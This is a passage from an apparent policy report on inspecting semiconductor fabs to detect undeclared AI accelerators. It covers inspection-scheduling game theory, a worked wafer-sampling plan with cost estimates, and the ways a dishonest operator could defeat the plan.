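Inspectors should also combine data from several months to detect small, steady falsifications. Suppose the operator hides 30,000 dies over a year by understating yields by 0.06 dies per wafer. If inspectors test each month separately and hold the yearly false alarm probability to 1%, they have about a 6% chance of detecting the falsification. If they pool the year's 1,104 wafers into one test with the same false alarm probability, the chance is about 40%. Even 40% is optimistic, since a systematic error of 0.1 dies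 per wafer would be larger than the falsification.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends partly on deterrence. A threshold that rarely raises false alarms protects honest fabs but misses more violations. In some of the models in *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), inspectors do best to announce the lowest false alarm probability that makes honesty the operator's better choice. If the gain from cheating is large enough, no threshold can deter the operator.

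### Choosing dates when the operator can wait

Inspectors who can't visit every month have to decide when to go. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger assume that an operator starts one violation during the year and wants it to go undetected for as long as possible. The violation leaves lasting evidence. Inspectors miss the violation on each visit with probability β, a full inventory at the end of the year always reveals it, and there are no false alarms.

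Suppose there is one visit, at time t in a year of length T. An operator who starts cheating at once will escape detection for (1 − β)t + βT on average, because inspectors either find the violation at the visit or have to wait for the inventory. An operator who sees the inspectors leave and then starts will escape for T − t. The inspectors do best to make these equal, which gives

t = T(1 − β)/(2 − β), with an average time to detection of T/(2 − β)

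If the visit never misses, the best date is the middle of the year and the average time to detection is six months. With k visits, the average is T/(k + 1 − kβ), so two visits that never miss reduce it to four months.

Inspectors lose nothing by announcing these dates, because only the average date matters to an operator who can see each visit and respond to it. Surprise helps if the operator can't observe inspections, as might happen with remote checks. The average time to detection with one inspection is then T·e^−(1−β), or about 4.4 months if the inspection is perfect.

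Avenhaus and Krieger recommend announcing inspections that would otherwise be unannounced, and acknowledge that this may seem surprising. Their result depends on the evidence staying in place even if the operator knows the date. A fab operator with notice could swap wafers or ship them, so the result would not justify announcing visits to a fab.

The same formula can help inspectors choose between one thorough visit and two lighter ones. In a store with 100 seals, one of them broken, the average time to detection is just under seven months whether inspectors check 78 seals in one visit or 39 in each of two. In the model fab, two visits would be better, because the first 46 wafers in a sample add more to the chance of detection than the next 46. If the operator hid 1,000 wafers every month once it started, the average time to detection would be 6.3 months with one sample of 92 and 5.1 months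 with two samples of 46.

Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001), in *Timely inspection and deterrence*, use a critical time instead. Inspectors make an agreed number of visits, k, during a period that contains L critical times. The operator cheats at most once, and detection counts only if it comes within the critical time. If the operator plans in advance and there are no false alarms, inspectors should make every interval equally likely to receive a visit. The chance of timely detection is then

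(1 − β)k/L

If the critical time is one month and each visit has a 90% chance of detection, four visits a year would give a 30% chance of timely detection. To deter an operator whose gain from cheating equaled the penalty, that chance would have to exceed 50%, which would take seven visits a year.

The effect of false alarms on the best inspection schedule depends on which ones hurt the operator. If only those before the violation do, waiting to cheat becomes less attractive, and inspectors should visit more often early in the period. If those after the violation also hurt the operator, Avenhaus and Krieger's 2020 book shows that equal chances of a visit throughout the period are best again.

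An operator who knows how many visits to expect could wait until the last one is over before breaking the rules. For this reason, Krieger and Avenhaus (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, find no deterrent effect in a model with a fixed number of visits, and compare it with one that fixes only the expected number. If each month had an independent one-in-three chance of a visit, fab inspectors would average four visits a year, and the operator could never be sure that the last one was over. The inspectors would need a flexible budget, since about 7% of years would have seven or more visits.

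In von Stengel's extension of Dresher's game, the operator can cheat once in each period until inspectors catch it, and it keeps what it has already gained. With 12 months, four inspections and a penalty equal to the gain from one violation, the formulas give a 29% chance of inspection in the first month, however many violations the operator plans. An operator that planned eight violations would gain, on average, about 1.0 times the value of a successful violation, compared with 0.42 times if it planned only one.

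Sampling every month's output avoids most of these difficulties, because the operator never has a month without sampling. The models matter more for occasional checks, such as searching the factory floor for unlisted wafers or auditing machine logs.

### Predictable or random visits

The economics paper *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) studies when predictable inspections work better than random ones. In its model, a manager hires a worker for a project that can end in success or disaster. Working makes success more likely, and slacking makes disaster more likely. The manager commits to a schedule of costly inspections and ends the project if one of them uncovers slacking. Any evidence of slacking remains until an inspection finds it.

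Inspections at regular intervals are cheapest if the worker's main task is to achieve a success, because slacking makes success less likely and the project will probably still be running when the next inspection comes. Random inspections are cheapest if the main task is to prevent a disaster, because slacking may end the project early, which gives a worker who slacks less reason to fear a distant inspection than one that could come tomorrow.

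A cheating fab is probably closer to the disaster case, because a whistleblower or an intelligence agency could expose it before the next scheduled visit. The comparison is loose, since inspectors can't fire a government the way a manager can fire a worker.

Imperfect inspections weaken the case for random timing. If slacking does not always leave evidence, a worker who has just passed an inspection will probably pass another one soon afterward. Ball and Knoepfle find that the manager should then leave a quiet period after each inspection before returning to random timing. If inspections are imprecise enough, inspecting at regular intervals becomes best even when the main task is to prevent a disaster.

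American nursing homes show the danger of a predictable gap between inspections when evidence does not last. Their inspections are typically unannounced but often follow a predictable schedule. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that the homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached. Patient survival followed the same pattern. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related concern that AI developers could use a predictable review schedule to curate documents or influence how staff behave.

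Finished wafers can leave a fab within weeks, so its operator could exploit a quiet period between inspections, much as the nursing homes did. Inspectors should visit on a random day each month and sometimes return soon afterward, so that an operator who passes an inspection on the third of the month cannot count on four undisturbed weeks.

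## A worked sampling plan for a leading-edge fab

With reported 2026 figures instead of the model fab's round numbers, a plan to detect 10,000 undeclared accelerators in a month requires sampling 217 wafers, about 66 of which need destructive analysis. The capacity, die size and yield figures come from published reports and estimates. The stratum sizes, test error rates and working times are assumptions, because nobody appears to have measured them for this kind of inspection.

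### Capacity, dies and yield in 2026

Capacity depends on what counts as one fab. Global Semi Research, an industry newsletter, puts a single building phase for TSMC's 3 nm process at 25,000 wafers a month. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing*, reports 20,000 for Fab 20, which uses TSMC's newer 2 nm process, but rates the claim as only plausible. Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona can probably start about 40,000 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. TrendForce gives about 10,000 a week, or about 43,000 a month.

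Groups of buildings have much higher monthly volumes. TSMC started nearly 150,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) puts second-quarter capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 a month. Much of that capacity is at Fab 18, a complex with eight phases. TSMC reports that its six largest sites had a combined capacity of more than 13 million wafers in 2025. That averages about 180,000 a month per site, but it includes much older processes.

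The plan keeps the model fab's 40,000 wafers a month in 1,600 lots, which turns out to be realistic for one large fab.

Current accelerators use very large dies. According to NVIDIA, the leading designer, its newest accelerator, Rubin, joins two dies that are each about as large as a lithography machine can print. Shilov's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* gives die sizes of 814 to 850 mm² for earlier NVIDIA accelerators.

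A full exposure field measures 26 mm by 33 mm, or 858 mm². Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip production, assumes that the outer 3 mm of a wafer is unusable, which leaves a circle 294 mm across. Eight rows of fields fit inside it, with 4, 8, 10, 10, 10, 10, 8 and 4 fields, so the wafer holds 64 dies of this size. A few more might fit if the dies were slightly smaller.

Epoch AI puts the yield of advanced processes at 50% to 85%, with larger dies doing worse. Packaging then loses another 1% to 5% with the mature version of the technology and somewhat more with the version used for NVIDIA's two-die designs. The plan assumes a 65% die yield and a 95% packaging yield:

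accelerators per wafer = 64 × 0.65 × 0.95 ÷ 2 = 19.8, rounded to 20

The published ranges would give anything from 15 to 27. At 20 per wafer, a full lot of 25 wafers yields 500 accelerators.

### How many accelerators make a large cluster

The largest AI data center in the autumn of 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes a first phase of about 110,000 accelerators, a second of the same size and a third of at least 220,000. Its predecessor, Colossus 1, had roughly 230,000 in 2025, according to OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2*. Many useful clusters are far smaller. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists a cluster of 8,192 accelerators at the cloud company CoreWeave and one of 13,800 at the French developer Mistral.

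A goal quantity of 100,000 accelerators therefore corresponds to one early phase of the largest site, and 10,000 corresponds to a sizable commercial cluster. A goal quantity of 1,000 would fill only 14 of NVIDIA's current 72-accelerator racks.

These comparisons go out of date quickly, so the parties would need to review the goal regularly. Colossus 1 set the record in September 2024 with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, NVIDIA's main accelerator at the time, and Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled about every seven months.

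### Wafers to draw for each goal

The table applies the IAEA formula to a month's output of 40,000 wafers. It assumes a complete list, a perfect test and a random draw of individual wafers.

| Goal (accelerators) | Hidden wafers | Share of month's output | Sample for 50% detection | Sample for 90% detection | Sample for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.125% | 551 | 1,801 | 2,327 |
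| 10,000 | 500 | 1.25% | 56 | 184 | 239 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 12.5% | 6 | 19 | 24 |

For 10,000 accelerators at 90%, for example, the calculation is 40,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/500)) = 183.8, which rounds up to 184.

Unlike the other goals, the smallest requires inspectors to open every lot, because its sample of 1,801 wafers exceeds the month's 1,600 lots. They would also have to take a second wafer from about one lot in eight. One wafer from every lot would give only an 87% chance of detection if the operator had put its 50 hidden wafers in 50 different lots.

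The full plan uses the middle goal, 10,000 accelerators in a month, with a 90% chance of detection. The operator would have to hide 500 wafers, or 20 full lots.

### The monthly plan

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI accelerators had about 10% to 12% of advanced logic capacity in 2025. Most of the rest goes to smaller chips, such as phone processors, but some ordinary processors also have very large dies. For example, the main die of NVIDIA's Vera is as large as one of Rubin's dies, according to Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*.

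The plan therefore assumes that 10,000 of the 40,000 wafers carry large dies and 30,000 carry small ones. Another 2,000 test and engineering wafers form a third stratum. Inspectors assume that their tests recognize 90% of the hidden wafers they draw, so they calculate the sample as if there were 450 hidden wafers instead of 500.

| Stratum | Wafers a month | Wafers × (1 − 0.1^(1/450)) | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
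| Large dies | 10,000 | 51.0 | 52 |
| Small dies | 30,000 | 153.1 | 154 |
| Test and engineering wafers | 2,000 | 10.2 | 11 |
| **Total** | **42,000** | | **217** |

Each month, inspectors take one wafer from each of 217 lots, about 13% of the month's lots, and photograph two complete fields at random positions on each wafer, for a total of 434 fields. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* suggests that Rubin's two main dies are probably identical, so one reference image should be enough to recognize either.

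Inspectors next check the 154 small-die wafers, where they only need to confirm that the dies are small. If this screen wrongly flags 2% of honest wafers, about three a month go on to destructive analysis. For the other 63 wafers, inspectors might not be able to tell an accelerator from a similar processor in a photograph, so they take dies from every wafer for destructive analysis, which brings the total to about 66 destructive tests a month.

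Inspectors also retest dies that the operator declared as failures. If all 10,000 large-die wafers carried accelerators, they would have 640,000 dies, of which 224,000 would really fail. To build 10,000 extra accelerators, the operator would have to pass off about 21,000 working dies as failures, which would make up 8.6% of the declared failures. Retesting 26 declared failures would give inspectors a 90% chance of including a working die. If a retest has only a 90% chance of identifying a working die, they would need to retest 29 to keep the same overall chance of finding one.

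Finally, inspectors look for unlisted wafers on the factory floor. If the operator starts 500 of them every month, about 1,500 will be in production alongside the 120,000 listed wafers, and looking up 186 wafers picked at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one unlisted wafer. If the operator starts 500 in a single month and then stops, three monthly checks will take place before the batch leaves, and the overall chance is again about 90%.

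Epoch AI assumes that about ten weeks pass between finishing a wafer and selling the accelerators made from it, with a range of eight to 14 weeks. A laboratory that reported within eight weeks would therefore usually report before anyone could use the hidden chips.

### Yearly totals and false alarms

The plan calls for examining 2,604 wafers a year. The table shows how many checks of each kind this involves per year and how many false flags inspectors should expect from an honest fab. The error rates are assumptions.

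| Check | Number a year | Assumed rate of false flags | Expected false flags a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening small-die wafers | 1,848 | 2% | 37 |
| Destructive analysis | 792 | 0.1% | 0.8 |
| Retesting failed dies | 348 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| Looking up wafers on the floor | 2,232 | 0.1% | 2.2 |

The 37 flags from screening are routine, because the plan already sends those wafers to the laboratory. The other checks produce about three false flags a year. If inspectors accuse the fab only after a second, independent check with the same error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 3%. Without the second check, they would expect more than 30 false alarms in that time.

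Real mistakes are harder to dismiss, because a second test will confirm them. If an honest fab mislabeled one wafer in 10,000, the sample would include a mislabeled wafer about once every four years.

An operator who cheated more slowly, aiming for 100,000 accelerators in a year, would have to hide about 417 wafers a month, and inspectors would still have a 98% chance of detecting this within two months.

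### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. For simplicity, it treats the 40,000 wafers as a single stratum, for which the plan's assumptions give a sample of 205. The last column shows the chance of detection if inspectors drew 205 wafers without knowing that the plan's original assumption was wrong.

| Change | Hidden wafers on the list | Sample for 90% detection | Detection with 205 wafers |
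|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 205 | 90% |
| Yield of 50% | 658 | 156 | 95% |
| Yield of 85% | 387 | 264 | 83% |
| One die per accelerator | 250 | 408 | 69% |
| Four dies per accelerator | 1,000 | 103 | 99% |
| Identification probability of 50% | 500 | 367 | 72% |
| Identification probability of 99% | 500 | 186 | 92% |
| 0.6% of output missing from the list | 250 | 408 | 69% |
| 1.25% of output missing from the list | 0 | impossible | 0% |
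| Fab with 20,000 wafers a month | 500 | 103 | 99% |
| Fab with 175,000 wafers a month | 500 | 894 | 41% |

The completeness of the list matters most. An operator who keeps 1.25% of the fab's output off the list can hide the whole goal quantity in that share, where sampling from the list cannot detect it. Every other problem in the table has a solution, even if it is expensive.

A complex as large as TSMC's whole 3 nm operation would need more than four times the sample, so inspectors must define the fab's boundary before they calculate anything.

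The sample size depends less on yield than might be expected, given how closely fabs guard that figure. Across the published range of yields, it varies from 156 to 264 wafers. Inspectors who don't know the yield can assume 85% and draw 59 more wafers. Poor yields let inspectors draw fewer wafers, because an operator has to hide more of them. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that yields on large dies at China's most advanced fabs were rumored to be low. At a 30% yield, an operator would have to hide about 1,100 wafers, and a sample of 94 would be enough.

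The number of dies per accelerator matters largely because the goal is set in accelerators instead of computing power. An accelerator with one die usually does less computing than one with two. Epoch AI estimates that the first 110,000 accelerators in Colossus 2 had the computing power of 278,000 H100s, which have one die each. To match 10,000 of these newer accelerators, an operator would need about 25,000 H100s, or 625 wafers instead of 500. If the goal were set in computing power, the switch to one-die chips would make cheating easier to detect.

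Designs with more dies may come later. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026), the market expected four dies in the successor to Rubin, but production plans still centered on two.

A goal set in computing power requires more sampling with each new chip generation, because an operator can hide the same computing power in fewer wafers. Chu and colleagues put Rubin at about 1.6 times the speed of its predecessor for calculations with 16-bit numbers and 3.5 times for those with 4-bit numbers. For a goal equivalent to 10,000 of the older accelerators, an operator using Rubin would need to hide only 313 wafers if the agreement measured 16-bit speed, or 143 if it measured 4-bit speed. The sample would rise from 205 to 327 or 710, respectively. The parties should expect to increase the sample every few years or accept a larger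 goal.

### What the plan would cost

Laboratory capacity is probably the largest burden. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how long it takes to identify an advanced die by destructive analysis of a small patch of its circuit, so the table uses rough limits of two days and two weeks per wafer. It assumes each set of equipment runs 350 days a year, and it applies the same three strata and 90% identification probability to all three goals.

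| Goal (accelerators) | Wafers drawn a month | Destructive tests a month | Equipment sets at two days a wafer | Equipment sets at two weeks a wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,096 | 629 | 44 | 302 |
| 10,000 | 217 | 66 | 5 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 24 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

With equipment that costs millions of dollars a set, the middle goal looks affordable for an international agreement if each wafer takes two days, but expensive if each takes two weeks. A trial on a few dozen wafers would narrow that range and should probably come before any negotiation over sample sizes.

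The work at the fab is modest by comparison. These times are guesses that assume inspectors work in pairs for eight hours a day.

| Task | Assumed time for each pair | Person-days a month |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the list and drawing the sample | 3 days | 6 |
| Fetching and photographing 217 wafers | 20 minutes a wafer | 18 |
| Looking up 186 wafers on the floor | 5 minutes a wafer | 4 |
| Retesting 29 failed dies | 15 minutes a die | 2 |
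| Seals, camera recordings and follow-up | 5 days | 10 |
| **Total** | | **40** |

At 200 working days a year, 480 person-days would occupy two or three full-time inspectors. If everything took twice as long, the fab would need five. Photographing the wafers would take 72 hours on one microscope, so a team with two could finish in about five working days.

The fab would lose few wafers. If all 66 wafers sent for destructive analysis each month were a total loss, the fab would lose 792 of its 480,000 wafers a year, or about 0.17% of output. Epoch AI estimates the price of a 3 nm wafer at $17,000 to $22,000. At $20,000 each, the lost wafers would be worth about $16 million a year, compared with $9.6 billion for the fab's whole output. Inspectors could avoid most of this loss by watching the fab cut the wafers and taking only failed dies.

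Holding finished wafers could cost the fab more than destroying some of them. With a holding time of 14 days, about 18,700 wafers worth $373 million would be in storage. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up that money would cost about $19 million a year. Customers waiting for scarce chips might also object to the delay, though wafers would leave as fast as before after the first two weeks.

### Where the plan fails

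The plan is weak against small violations. An operator that hid 1,000 accelerators in one month and then stopped would have only a 21% chance of being caught. If it hid 1,000 every month, the chance would reach 94% after a year, but by then it would have hidden 12,000.

A plan designed to detect 1,000 accelerators would be hard to justify. Inspectors would have to send about 500 large-die wafers to the laboratory each month. If those wafers carried accelerators and the tests ruined them, inspectors would destroy about 10,000 accelerators a month to look for 1,000. Sampling only failed dies would spare the working chips, but the laboratory would still need 44 to 302 sets of equipment.

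Wafers missing from the list are a more serious weakness, because they can defeat the plan at any scale. The floor check covers only the places inspectors can reach, and modern fabs are closely connected. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC manages its largest sites through one central system that lets several fabs work as one and makes it easier to move production between them. A dishonest company with a similar system could route 500 wafers a month through a building outside the agreed boundary. Inspectors would then depend on stock balances, which would show a gap of about 1.2% in the supply of blank wafers.

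Inspectors could also notice hidden accelerators at the packaging stage. Each Rubin accelerator contains eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so an operator with 10,000 hidden accelerators would need 80,000 stacks. Epoch AI finds that the four largest designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and of the main advanced packaging technology in 2025. An unexplained order might therefore stand out more in these markets than 500 wafers would in a fab, although an operator with its own memory supplier could avoid the open market.

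Sampling also can't detect a genuine wafer that goes to the wrong buyer. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained thousands of leading-edge wafers from TSMC by ordering through other Chinese companies, although US export controls bar it from getting such chips. Those wafers could have matched their declared product, in which case even an inspector who tested every one would have found nothing wrong.

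The plan also covers only one fab. TrendForce reported in August 2026 that TSMC's combined 3 nm and 2 nm production could exceed 260,000 wafers a month by early in the fourth quarter. To detect 10,000 accelerators hidden anywhere in that output, inspectors would have to sample about 1,330 wafers a month. If a quarter of the output carried large dies, as in the plan, more than 300 of those wafers would need destructive analysis.
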